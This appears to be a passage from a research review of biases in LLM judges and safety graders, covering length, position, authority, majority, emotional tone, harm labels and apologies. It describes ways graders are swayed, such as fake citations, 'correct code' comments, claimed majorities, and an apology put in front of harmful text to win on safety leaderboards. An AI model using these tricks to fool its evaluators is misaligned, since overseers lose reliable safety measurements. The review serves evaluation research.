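Two studies of the same five judges reached very different conclusions about length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between ordinary MT-Bench answers. Soumik had the judges compare 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, and the intended verdict was a tie. The second column of figures shows the longer version's net win rate as a fraction.

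| Judge | Ordinary answers: correlation between length and verdict | Expanded answers: net preference for the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The contrast between the two columns is too large to be explained by their different scales. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, so a preference for length on some questions could cancel out a penalty for padding on others. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single set of instructions. Soumik's test isolates length better, but it is small. Claude's apparent preference for brevity amounts to six pairs out of 50 and could be due to chance.

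How an experimenter changes the length also matters. When Soumik shortened answers by cutting them off, all five judges, including those that did not reward padding, chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models preferred correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. For the verbose versions, a model rewrote solutions to two or three times their length, explaining every step. One reward model, based on the older DeBERTa model, preferred the correct solution 83.7 percent of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5 percent when it was concise, a length bias of +34 points. After a correction for length, it chose correctly about 46 percent of the time in both cases, so its apparent skill had been a preference for long solutions. The other four reward models did better when the correct solution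 was concise, with biases from −7.5 to −25 points.

Whether judges favour shorter or longer answers may also depend on the task. The software company Fronset, in *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, reports that its judges picked answers that were shorter on average in 17 of 22 content tasks and longer in five. Those five were mostly summarising, extraction and analysis tasks. But the competing answers differed in quality, so some of the pattern may reflect which models did each task well.

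Most of these tests start from a bias researchers already suspected. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead looks for biases in cases where judges and humans disagree. It extracts features that might explain the disagreements, then alters them one at a time in cases where judge and humans agree and counts how often the judge reverses its choice. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the disagreements came from 1,830 cases in five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6 percent of verdicts on average, and 39.4 percent of GPT-4o's. A professional tone reversed 15.4 percent and technical jargon 8.3 percent. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts.

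These rates show how sensitive the judges are to presentation. But like Zhou and colleagues' measure, they leave out wrong verdicts that an alteration would have corrected, so they overstate the net harm. A comprehensive list may also contain more than the original answer did, so people might change their preference too. The 8.3 percent rate is within the range of noise floors that Ayyagari measured on identical inputs. The preprint's remedy, a regression that subtracts the estimated effect of each feature, corrected about 32 percent of the shifts.

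### A matched control for harm labels

A judge's preference for longer texts can hide the effect of a harm label, because the label adds words. Suppose an experimenter adds "A reviewer flagged this reply as dangerous" to one of two identical replies and has a judge choose the better one in both orders. If the judge favours longer texts, the two replies may win equally often because the extra words helped the labelled one as much as the accusation hurt it.

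A neutral sentence of the same length in the same place can reveal this. The experimenter replaces the label with "A reviewer received this reply on Tuesday" and repeats the test:

effect of the label = net win rate with the label − net win rate with the neutral sentence

If the labeled copy has a net win rate of 0 and the copy with the neutral sentence has one of +15 percent, the label's effect is −15 points. With a judge that penalizes padding, an experiment without the control could instead overstate the label's effect. Both sentences might produce a net win rate of −10 percent, and the experimenter would attribute the whole loss to the label. Because length bias differs in direction between judges, each judge needs its own control.

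If every labelled copy is exactly seven words longer than its plain counterpart, length-controlled scoring cannot separate the label's effect on the verdict from that of the extra words, because the two always occur together in the regression data. Comparing exact copies is not enough to rule out position bias, since judges that call identical texts a tie can still strongly favour one position when the texts differ slightly.

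The neutral control sentence must also appear where the label does, whether above or below the text. A sentence below the second answer is the last thing the judge reads before its verdict, while the same sentence below the first answer falls between the two answers. Swapping the answers, and moving each added sentence with its answer, balances these positions. Binary safety labeling has no second answer to swap, so the experimenter can test each sentence both above and below the text.

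Experiments that rewrite the whole answer are harder to control. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to add rich formatting or references, and notes that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the content. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) avoids this by changing only a label in the text's filename. Some labels name an AI model, and neutral labels in the same place, such as "_v2" and "_from_Catherine", serve as a comparison.

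No sentence is perfectly neutral. Even "A reviewer received this reply on Tuesday" might suggest that someone had a reason to review it, which could make a safety judge more likely to rate it harmful. Testing several nearly neutral sentences on the same texts as the label, including some that do not mention a reviewer, would show how much the result depends on the choice of sentence.

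## Authority, majority and sentiment effects

Apart from its length and position, a harm label's meaning could sway a judge through three well-known biases. "Our toxicologist flagged this reply" appeals to an expert's authority, "Most reviewers flagged this reply" appeals to a majority, and "This reply is disgusting" expresses negative emotion. Researchers have tested all three kinds of cue in general judging, but nearly all of their tests use praise or appeals to prestige, so blame may not have the opposite effect.

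### The CALM framework

CALM, the framework of twelve biases mentioned earlier, stands for Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, used it to test six judges, all of them models from the first half of 2024. The tests for authority, majority and sentiment compare two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and follow the same steps:

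1. The judge reads both answers and picks a winner.
2. A program changes one thing about an answer or about the judge's instructions.
3. The judge picks a winner from the changed version and, separately, from the original version again.
4. The researchers count how often each new verdict matches the first one.

In the authority test, GPT-4 Turbo invents a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person to suit an answer, and the program adds it to that answer. In the sentiment test, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone but keeps its conclusion. The majority test leaves the answers unchanged and adds one line to the judge's instructions: "{number}% of people believe that {chosen_model} is better in this question", where the number is 60, 70, 80 or 90.

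Step 4 produces two rates:

robustness rate = verdicts that stay the same after the change ÷ all pairs

consistency rate = verdicts that stay the same when nothing changes ÷ all pairs

The robustness rate is 100 percent minus the flip rate, and the consistency rate is 100 percent minus the noise floor. To allow for noise, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one rate from the other and call the result the excess:

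excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The table applies this subtraction to Ye and colleagues' results. All figures are percentages, with the excess in brackets. The authority and majority tests used pairs of preferred and rejected answers from public datasets. The sentiment test used mathematics and science questions, on which the judges were much more consistent.

| Judge | Preference pairs, no change | Fake citation | Claimed majority | Factual pairs, no change | Emotional rewrite |
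|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6 | 66.2 (24.4) | 68.8 (21.8) | 99.8 | 80.4 (19.4) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 84.6 (1.0) | 63.8 (21.8) | 99.0 | 65.3 (33.7) |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 78.7 (13.8) | 79.1 (13.4) | 99.8 | 69.9 (29.9) |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 79.6 (8.8) | 69.0 (19.4) | 97.0 | 67.9 (29.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 86.5 (5.0) | 61.0 (30.5) | 99.9 | 66.0 (33.9) |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 77.9 (12.5) | 71.0 (19.4) | 99.4 | 65.1 (34.3) |

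A judge's resistance to one cue did not predict its resistance to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the fewest verdicts of any judge when a fake citation appeared, but the most when the instructions claimed that a majority preferred one answer. Beyond its high noise floor, GPT-4 Turbo changed very few verdicts in response to citations, but more than a fifth in response to the majority claim.

The size of the majority made little difference. In the appendix to the preprint, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 56.3 percent of its verdicts when the line claimed 60 percent support and 62.7 percent when it claimed 90 percent. A judge that treated the claim as evidence should have changed more verdicts when the majority was larger. But the line appears in the judge's instructions, so a judge might reasonably treat it as a hint from whoever designed the evaluation.

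Individual flips are harder to interpret than the rates. In one of the preprint's examples, GPT-4 Turbo first chooses Assistant A's description of fresh bread, then switches to Assistant B when told that 70 percent of people prefer B. But its first explanation praises A for mentioning butter and the smell in the kitchen, which appear only in B's answer. Either the judge mixed up the answers or the preprint prints them in the wrong order, so the majority claim may have led the judge to correct a mistake.

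### Retesting on the judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests in October 2026 on seven LLM judges, two from CALM's original set and five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of these are language models with extra training for that purpose.

Most of the invented citations in CALM's released authority data belong to other questions, so Lukassen and colleagues generated new ones and attached each one to both the better and the worse answer. If Ye and colleagues ran their tests on the released data, their authority figures partly measure how judges react to irrelevant citations.

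An effect counts as a bias here only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of verdicts changed beyond noise is above 5 percent. By that standard, a claimed majority biased none of the five LLM judges from 2026. This resistance seems fragile, though. The majority claim changed 6 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond noise, but 26 and 27 percent for two decision models built on it. The decision models differ from Qwen3.8-27B in several ways, including that they give no explanation before the verdict, and the study's results don't show which difference matters.

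The effects of authority and emotional tone have not weakened since 2024, but the direction of the authority effect now looks different. The decision models penalised fake citations. The median model chose the better answer 66 percent of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81 percent when the worse answer had one and 41 percent when the better answer had one. The 2026 LLM judges also showed a bias when the citation was on the better answer, which suggests that they distrust fake citations too. This distrust may be reasonable, since the citations are invented and some are implausible. Only a test with real references could show whether these judges also reject good ones.

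CALM's own examples attach the citation to the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes answers for having citations looks robust or even skilled. Harm labels can mislead an experimenter in the same way. If only harmful replies carry the label, a judge that follows it blindly will look more accurate than one that ignores it.

Under the authority, position, majority and sentiment cues, the median decision model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points without changing the verdict on 19 to 24 percent of prompts.

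### Experts and majorities inside the answer

A claim of authority can also appear in the text under evaluation, where the judge has less reason to trust it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a programming task and a solution and asked whether the solution was correct. They collected 2,000 human-written programs in five languages, half of them wrong, removed the existing comments, and added a single new one, such as "This code is written by an expert developer". Comments don't change what a program does, so the correct verdict stays the same.

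The expert comment had small and mixed effects. GPT-4o accepted 88.0 percent of the correct JavaScript programs with the comment and 83.9 percent without it, and it rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer of the correct C++ programs with the comment (60.7 percent) than without it (65.2 percent).

A comment that read only "correct code" had a much larger effect. With it, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 83.3 percent of the correct Python programs, up from 49.0 percent, but rejected only 58.1 percent of the wrong ones, down from 83.5 percent. This comment resembles a harm label more closely than a claim of expertise does, because it states a verdict without giving reasons. However, the verdict is favourable, and the study included no neutral comment for comparison.

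In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which 14 judges scored wrong solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. They added phrases to the solutions such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" or "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution". Neither phrase makes a wrong solution more correct, so any rise in its score is unjustified.

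The detailed results cover four of the judges on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations. The expert phrase raised the average score in 18 of them and the majority phrase in 11, about what chance would produce. Where scores rose, the average increase was 2.5 percent for the expert phrase and 1.4 percent for the majority phrase. These averages overstate the typical effect because they leave out every combination in which the phrase did not raise the score. Across all six sets, the scores given by Qwen 2.5 72B rose by an average of about 0.9 percent with the expert phrase and fell by about 0.4 percent with the majority phrase. The expert phrase had a larger effect on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising its scores by 3.3 to 6.2 percent.

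A claimed majority changed between 13 and 31 percent of CALM's verdicts beyond noise, but hardly changed the mathematics scores. The source of the claim may explain part of this difference, since CALM's line comes from the instructions and the mathematics phrase comes from the solution's author, who has an interest in a high score. But CALM also used pairwise comparisons, often between answers of similar quality, where a slight preference is enough to change the winner. No experiment here tests the same sentence in both places, so the two explanations can't be separated.

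Hwang and colleagues found that instructing the judge to resist persuasion only partly reduced the effect. Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging Python programs. The "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as without the test cases, and the model still rejected fewer incorrect programs when the comment was present.

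### Attributing the same answer to a different source

Source attribution isolates prestige better than a citation does, because only the stated source of the answer changes. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown author. It reports that the labels shifted verdicts and that the judges' explanations often didn't mention the labels. According to the summary in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), the judges treated experts as the most credible, followed by humans and then language models.

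Because those explanations don't mention the label, reading a judge's reasons may not reveal the label's influence. Ye and colleagues had suggested that authority bias is usually explicit, with judges praising fake references, but their example is weak evidence for this. After GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to an answer with an invented web address, it praised the answer for citing World Bank statistics, which were already there before the address was added.

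Names of well-known models had a smaller effect in CALM, where revealing which model wrote each answer changed at most about 6 percent of verdicts beyond noise. Lukassen and colleagues found this bias in three of the eight decision models but in none of the 2026 LLM judges.

CALM also tests notes about an author's identity, which tell the judge, for example, that one of the assistants is a refugee or a woman. Lukassen and colleagues added a neutral control note that called the assistant a software engineer. For the decision models, the median excess was 3 percent for the identity notes and 4 percent for the neutral note. This does not show that the models treat people fairly, since real texts reveal identity through names or dialect and rarely through a stated label.

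### The tone of an answer and the tone of a comment about it

CALM's sentiment test changes the tone of the answer itself. The effect depended heavily on whether the better or the worse answer was rewritten, a difference the overall rates in the table don't show. GPT-4o kept 24.3 percent of its verdicts when the better answer sounded angry, but 98.7 percent when the worse one did. Fear and sadness had similar effects, while a cheerful tone had a smaller one. The judges marked down emotional answers, which changed the winner mainly when the emotional answer would otherwise have won.

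Whether this is a bias is debatable. One of the preprint's examples asks whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a formal answer until the rewrite made it angry and ended it with "Get it right!" The judge then objected that its "confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users". A judge of helpfulness can fairly hold rudeness against an answer. (It failed to notice, before or after, that both answers wrongly place "laughter" after "litter".)

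The rewrites may also change more than the tone. Both answers in these pairs are correct, and one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent, an advantage that an emotional rewrite can easily destroy. Lukassen and colleagues found that 90 percent of the variation in LLM judges' flips on this test came from the prompt, with some rewrites flipping nearly every judge and others almost none. Lighter edits have had much less effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, where human raters had confirmed that changes of tone left the quality intact, the unfavourable edits lowered the scores from Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.07 points out of 10. That experiment used scores instead of comparisons, which may explain some of the difference.

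An accusation expresses emotion in a comment about the answer. None of these studies varies that emotion while keeping the comment's verdict fixed, so we can't assume that their results for emotional answers also apply to accusations. A judge that marks down angry answers might also discount angry criticism, in which case a furious accusation would lower the answer's score less than a calm one. It might instead treat the anger as a sign that the offence is serious.

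A suitable test would keep the answer the same and independently vary the comment's verdict (safe or unsafe) and tone (calm or alarmed). Comparing "This reply is unsafe" with "I'm horrified, this reply is unsafe!" would then separate the effect of alarm from that of the verdict.

The closest evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues' appeals to pity, in which the writer of a solution admits that it may have limitations but stresses the effort and difficult circumstances behind it. These appeals raised scores in only 7 of 24 combinations, and Qwen 2.5 72B gave lower scores on all six sets of problems. The admission of weakness may have outweighed the appeal for sympathy, but the phrases contain both, so the scores can't separate their effects.

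### Praise and blame

*Inside the Unfair Judge* is the main exception to the focus on praise. Its experiment gave seven judges 4,500 answers to score from 1 to 10, each with favourable and unfavourable versions of the same cues. A favourable note might say that 92 percent of reviewers had found the answer helpful, and an unfavourable one that 87 percent had found it unhelpful. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over nine sets of questions, are:

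| Cue | Change in score, favourable version | Change in score, unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of most reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Name of a strong or weak model | +0.01 | −0.38 |

Unfavourable cues changed scores much more than favourable ones, and praise from reviewers even lowered them. The same broad pattern held for all seven judges. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues raised scores by an average of 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding the two that lowered them. The judges had room to give higher scores, since the average without any cue was only about 5.5.

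Part of the penalty may come from the presence of a note rather than its content. If any remark about reviewers lowers an answer's score by about 0.46 points, the switch from praise to blame accounts for the remaining 1.10. This division is rough because a judge may also treat advertised praise as suspicious.

One of the unfavourable notes comes close to an accusation by attributing the answer to a member of a group with a bad reputation, such as "provided by an extremist". With this note, scores from Llama 3.1 8B fell by 2.03 points on questions about social stereotypes, where an author's views might conceivably matter, and by 0.55 points on school arithmetic, where those views are irrelevant. But the note discredits the author without labelling the answer harmful, and the reviewers' note labels the answer unhelpful rather than harmful.

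Moon and colleagues' study of code judges provides a second comparison of prestige and blame. The expert comment had mixed effects, but in 95 percent of the cases tested, comments such as "A beginner wrote this snippet" made judges more likely to call a program wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct JavaScript programs fell from 67.2 to 48.4 percent and its rejection of wrong programs rose from 72.9 to 82.2 percent, so the comment made it stricter but no better at distinguishing correct programs from wrong ones. The test-case instruction that had failed against "correct code" nearly removed the beginner effect in Gemini 2.0 Flash's Python verdicts, but it also made the judge reject far more correct programs, even without any comment.

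However, blame does not always have the stronger effect. The "correct code" comment influenced most judges more than the beginner comment did, which suggests that a direct verdict can matter more than a remark about the author. The study did not include an "incorrect code" comment. Pairwise tests don't isolate the effect of a negative verdict either, because a claim that 90 percent of people prefer one answer also implies that they think less of the other. When a judge scores a single reply for safety, there is no second answer to benefit from the blame, so the effect of calling that reply dangerous has to be measured directly.

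## Warnings and moral language inside the judged response

Chatbots often apologise, warn or moralise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge may come to treat this language as a sign that a response is safe, even when the harmful content follows in full. It may also treat any mention of danger as evidence of harm.

### An apology in front of unchanged text

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant looked for the first of these errors. They used 576 prompts on five subjects: child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several chatbots answered the prompts, and the researchers grouped the replies into 2,303 pairs, half of them about child sexual abuse material. Trained annotators chose the safer reply in each pair. Eleven models from five families then did the same task as judges, answering "A", "B" or "Tie" without an explanation.

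The researchers altered the replies in four ways. They put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of a reply, added an invented source attributing it to Wikipedia and academic research, had a model reword it at greater length, or ended it by asking whether the user needed anything else. They included the closing question because chatbots often offer more help after refusing. They also measured position bias with a swap test.

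The table gives the results of the tie test, which pairs each reply with an altered copy of itself, and of the more realistic win-rate test. The first figure in each cell is the altered copy's net win rate, in percent. The second is the change, in percentage points, in a model's win rate after the researchers altered all its replies. For position, a positive figure means the judge favoured the first reply.

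| Judge | Apology | Position | Fake source | Greater length | Offer of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +66 / +6 | +9 / +18 | −19 / 0 | +8 / 0 | +5 / +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 / +12 | +64 / +4 | +2 / −1 | +1 / 0 | −1 / −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 / +1 | 0 / +13 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Command R | −49 / −8 | −36 / 0 | −48 / −8 | +8 / −1 | −4 / 0 |
| Mistral Large | +39 / +1 | 0 / −12 | −3 / −5 | −5 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
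| Mistral 8x7B | +40 / +5 | +1 / −1 | −9 / −5 | −22 / −2 | +2 / +2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 / +4 | −1 / −16 | −4 / 0 | −5 / 0 | −17 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 / +10 | −11 / −29 | −16 / −5 | −12 / −1 | +10 / +1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 / +15 | +5 / −4 | −10 / −3 | −25 / −1 | −14 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | +83 / +13 | 0 / −15 | −4 / −7 | −14 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 / +12 | +1 / −23 | −7 / −5 | −9 / −1 | +2 / 0 |

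Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Command R preferred the copy without it, while Command R Plus, a larger model from the same company, was barely affected. When the two replies differed in more than the apology, adding it still raised a model's win rate by 10 points or more with five of the judges. A developer could gain that much on a safety leaderboard by adding a one-sentence apology to every reply, without removing any harmful content.

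The added sentence expresses regret and also claims that the chatbot has refused. In one of the researchers' examples, it is immediately followed by a series of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, so the claim is false and deserves no credit.

The judges' instructions may have contributed to the preference. They included two worked examples. In one, the correct choice was a reply that condemned population control rather than one that explained it, which may have taught the judges to reward disapproval. In the other, a short reply and a wordier version of it counted as a tie, which may be one reason length mattered so little. Only a test with different instructions would show how much the examples influenced the results.

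Adding a fake source mostly lowered a reply's rating. Ten judges rated the reply lower in the tie test, though usually only slightly, and no model's win rate rose in the more realistic test. The invented source was the same for every topic, and its web address suggested a site about online safety. A judge is arguably right to penalize such a source under a text about chemtrails, as with the mismatched citations in CALM's data.

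Length and the closing offer of help changed win rates by two points at most. Position had the largest effect on win rates, and most of the judges it affected strongly favoured the second reply.

Agreement with the human annotators did not predict resistance to the apology. GPT-4o mini agreed with them on 69 percent of pairs, one of the better results, but it was among the judges that the apology influenced most. Command R Plus resisted the apology, yet its 62 percent agreement was the joint lowest. A judge that calls too many pairs a tie would also show high resistance and low agreement, so Command R Plus's resistance may not reflect a better grasp of safety. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command models.

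They also tried panels that decide by majority vote. The best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and it did well partly because the last two favour opposite positions. It was much steadier than most single judges but still favoured apologies, as two of its three members did.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant acknowledge that the annotators had detailed training in what counts as safe, which the judges lacked. Command R wrote the longer versions of the replies, so it and Command R Plus may have favoured their own family's style. The judges are also old, all dating from 2024 or slightly earlier.

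Chatbots' refusals have changed since then. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in at most 4 percent. Refusals now tend to moralise instead. The 16 models justified 70 percent of their refusals by saying that the request was harmful, illegal or wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 percent of its refusals. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals.

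An apology is therefore a weaker sign of refusal than it used to be, at least for these two companies, and moral language is a stronger one. A judge that relies on such signs might now be easier to sway with a moral remark than with "I'm sorry". This is a conjecture, since newer judges were also trained on a lot of older text. Repeating the tie test on current models with both kinds of sentence would show whether it is true.

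### Cautions about danger

*Style Over Substance* tested how language about danger affects somewhat newer judges. It used 600 chatbot replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. The chatbot had complied in half of the replies and refused in the rest. The researchers added fixed texts before or after the replies and checked that the replies stayed identical.

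Eight judges then labelled each version safe or unsafe. One was a simple keyword filter. The others were GPT-4o mini with two sets of grading instructions, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two models built for content moderation, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

One of the added texts, placed at the end of the harmful replies, was a caution that the information was dangerous, that the chatbot had shared it reluctantly and that the user should never try any of it. None of the eight judges changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe" because of it, and some became stricter. Llama Guard 4 had missed 23 of the 300 harmful replies without the caution and caught 16 of those with it. GPT-4o mini, under the more general of its two sets of instructions, caught seven of the nine it had missed. Claude and DeepSeek each caught five more, but DeepSeek's verdicts were so noisy that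 its figure is weak evidence of an effect. Only Llama Guard's change remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of texts tested.

These changes may not be real improvements. Only harmful replies carried this caution, so the judges may have taken the word "dangerous" as proof of harm. To find out, researchers would have to add the same caution to harmless answers, such as advice on cleaning with bleach, and count how many the judges wrongly label harmful. They can't use the benign half of the collection because it consists entirely of refusals.

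The word "dangerous" may not have made the judges stricter, either. Claude caught ten missed replies with each of two other additions that did not call the information dangerous, compared with five with the caution. The researchers did not add a neutral sentence to the harmful replies, so part of the effect could come from any extra text. Some reassuring framings, by contrast, made certain judges miss harm they had recognised when the framing was absent.

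The refusals received danger language of two kinds. One was a closing lecture on how such requests can enable "real harm, weapons, and violence". The other was an opening phrase that described the user's request as being about weapons, explosives and hurting people, whether or not it was. A judge that reacts to alarming words should have called many of these refusals unsafe, but false alarms remained rare:

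| Judge | Noise floor | New false alarms, lecture | New false alarms, opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, strict instructions | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

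The percentages are shares of the refusals that the judge had correctly labelled safe, so they leave out cases where the judge changed a mistaken unsafe verdict to safe. With the lecture added, Qwen changed nine verdicts from unsafe to safe and none from safe to unsafe. With the opening phrase, GPT-4o mini under the strict instructions changed 12 verdicts from unsafe to safe and four from safe to unsafe. The highest figure in the table, 2.3 percent, comes from six refusals and is not statistically significant after correction. The danger language therefore did not clearly make judges more likely to label refusals unsafe, and it may have made some judges more likely to label them safe.

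Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The labels came from an automatic classifier, and two people who checked 145 items disagreed with about 8 percent of its labels. In ten cases where a judge seemed to have flagged a refusal by mistake, they found usable harmful content in the reply.

The researchers note several other limits. They wrote only nine texts and did not vary their length or position, and the general-purpose judges are small or mid-tier models. The replies come from chatbots two generations old, and about 60 percent of the replies break off mid-sentence because of a length limit. A closing caution looks odd after half a sentence, and a judge might react differently to one that follows a complete answer. Only one of the two annotators was independent of the study, and that person saw only 40 items.

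The grading instructions probably matter too. Most of the general-purpose judges had instructions that moralising and disclaimers do not make a reply unsafe, and that a disclaimer does not excuse harmful detail. A judge without this guidance might give disclaimers or moralising more weight.

### Whether a warning is part of the content

The researchers count any shift in the verdict away from the correct label as an error, because the response still contains all the harmful text. This assumes that a warning can't make a harmful response acceptable, and safety researchers disagree about that.

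In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) gave 70 models 509 harmful programming requests, on subjects such as malware and copyright infringement, and sorted the responses into refusals, harmless information, answers with a warning and answers without one. They rank an answer with a warning as less harmful than one without, but classify both as "unsafe answering". *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on building safety into an earlier stage of training, similarly instructs its judge to classify a response as an answer, not a refusal, if it opens with a disclaimer and then provides the harmful information.

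*Code Red!* bases its four classes on those of *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset of risky questions, but the two treat warnings in opposite ways. *Do-Not-Answer* counts a cautious answer with a suitable disclaimer as generally harmless. It notes that general suggestions and advice to see a professional can be better than no answer to a health question.

The two schemes suit different requests. Al-Kaswan and colleagues deliberately discarded prompts that also had legitimate uses, leaving only requests that a model should not fulfil, with or without a warning. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) includes questions that deserve a useful answer and reports that the *Do-Not-Answer* classes were unsuitable for them. It instead asks up to five specific questions for each type of risk, such as whether an ordinary person could obtain the information legally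 from public sources, which a disclaimer does not affect.

In some settings, however, the verdict depends on the disclaimer. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists specialised advice among the benchmark's 12 hazard categories. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, financial, medical, legal or electoral advice violates the standard if it lacks a disclaimer. A judge that applies this rule correctly must change its verdict when someone adds the missing disclaimer. An experiment that treated every such change as a bias would count this correct judgment as an error.

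A warning can also count against a response. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had models translate and summarise court material and treated any added caveat about the material's sensitivity as a fault. A court needs an accurate translation of violent testimony, without the translator's disapproval.

Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear whom the warning is supposed to protect. A patient who reads "check with your doctor before combining these" is the person at risk and presumably wants to avoid the harm, so the warning makes the advice safer. A warning to someone who asks for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) doesn't protect the victims, because they never see it. Requests about self-harm are harder, because the reader is the person at risk but may not want to avoid the harm.

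A warning should therefore be able to change the judge's verdict on medical advice but not on ransomware. By this standard, *Style Over Substance* is right to treat its closing caution as irrelevant, at least when a reply helps the user harm other people.

Asking judges about warnings separately makes the decision more explicit, but they disagree about warnings too. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models assess GPT-4o mini's replies on several criteria, including safety and warnings. The judges broadly agreed about replies on violence and crime. On advice in regulated fields and similar requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges were more lenient. Command A, a newer model from Cohere,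 was more likely than the others to mark replies as containing warnings. It was also the least consistent, giving the same answer about warnings across translations of a reply 70 percent of the time, compared with at least 93 percent for the others.

People can miss warnings as well. The three researchers who labelled 1,000 responses for *Code Red!* agreed very closely overall. When they disagreed, one of the two main reasons was that someone had overlooked a brief caution in a long answer.

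### Refusals that cite ethics

When a chatbot refuses a request, moral language may make up most of the response the judge reads. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how people and models rate such refusals. It used 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts and can declare a tie. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs.

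A classifier that was right about 88 percent of the time sorted the replies. Ethical refusals cite harm, law or morality, while technical refusals cite a limitation such as the lack of current data. Ethical disclaimers raise a concern but still answer at least part of the request. The table shows how often each kind of reply won, with its share of wins after excluding ties in brackets:

| Kind of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
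|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% (52%) | 46% (51%) | 50% (52%) |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% (53%) | 46% (50%) | 49% (50%) |
| Ethical refusal | 8% (14%) | 31% (38%) | 27% (32%) |
| Technical refusal | 16% (26%) | 27% (31%) | 24% (27%) |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. This is partly because the models declared far fewer ties than users did, which raised the win rates of all kinds of reply. A smaller gap remains when ties are excluded.

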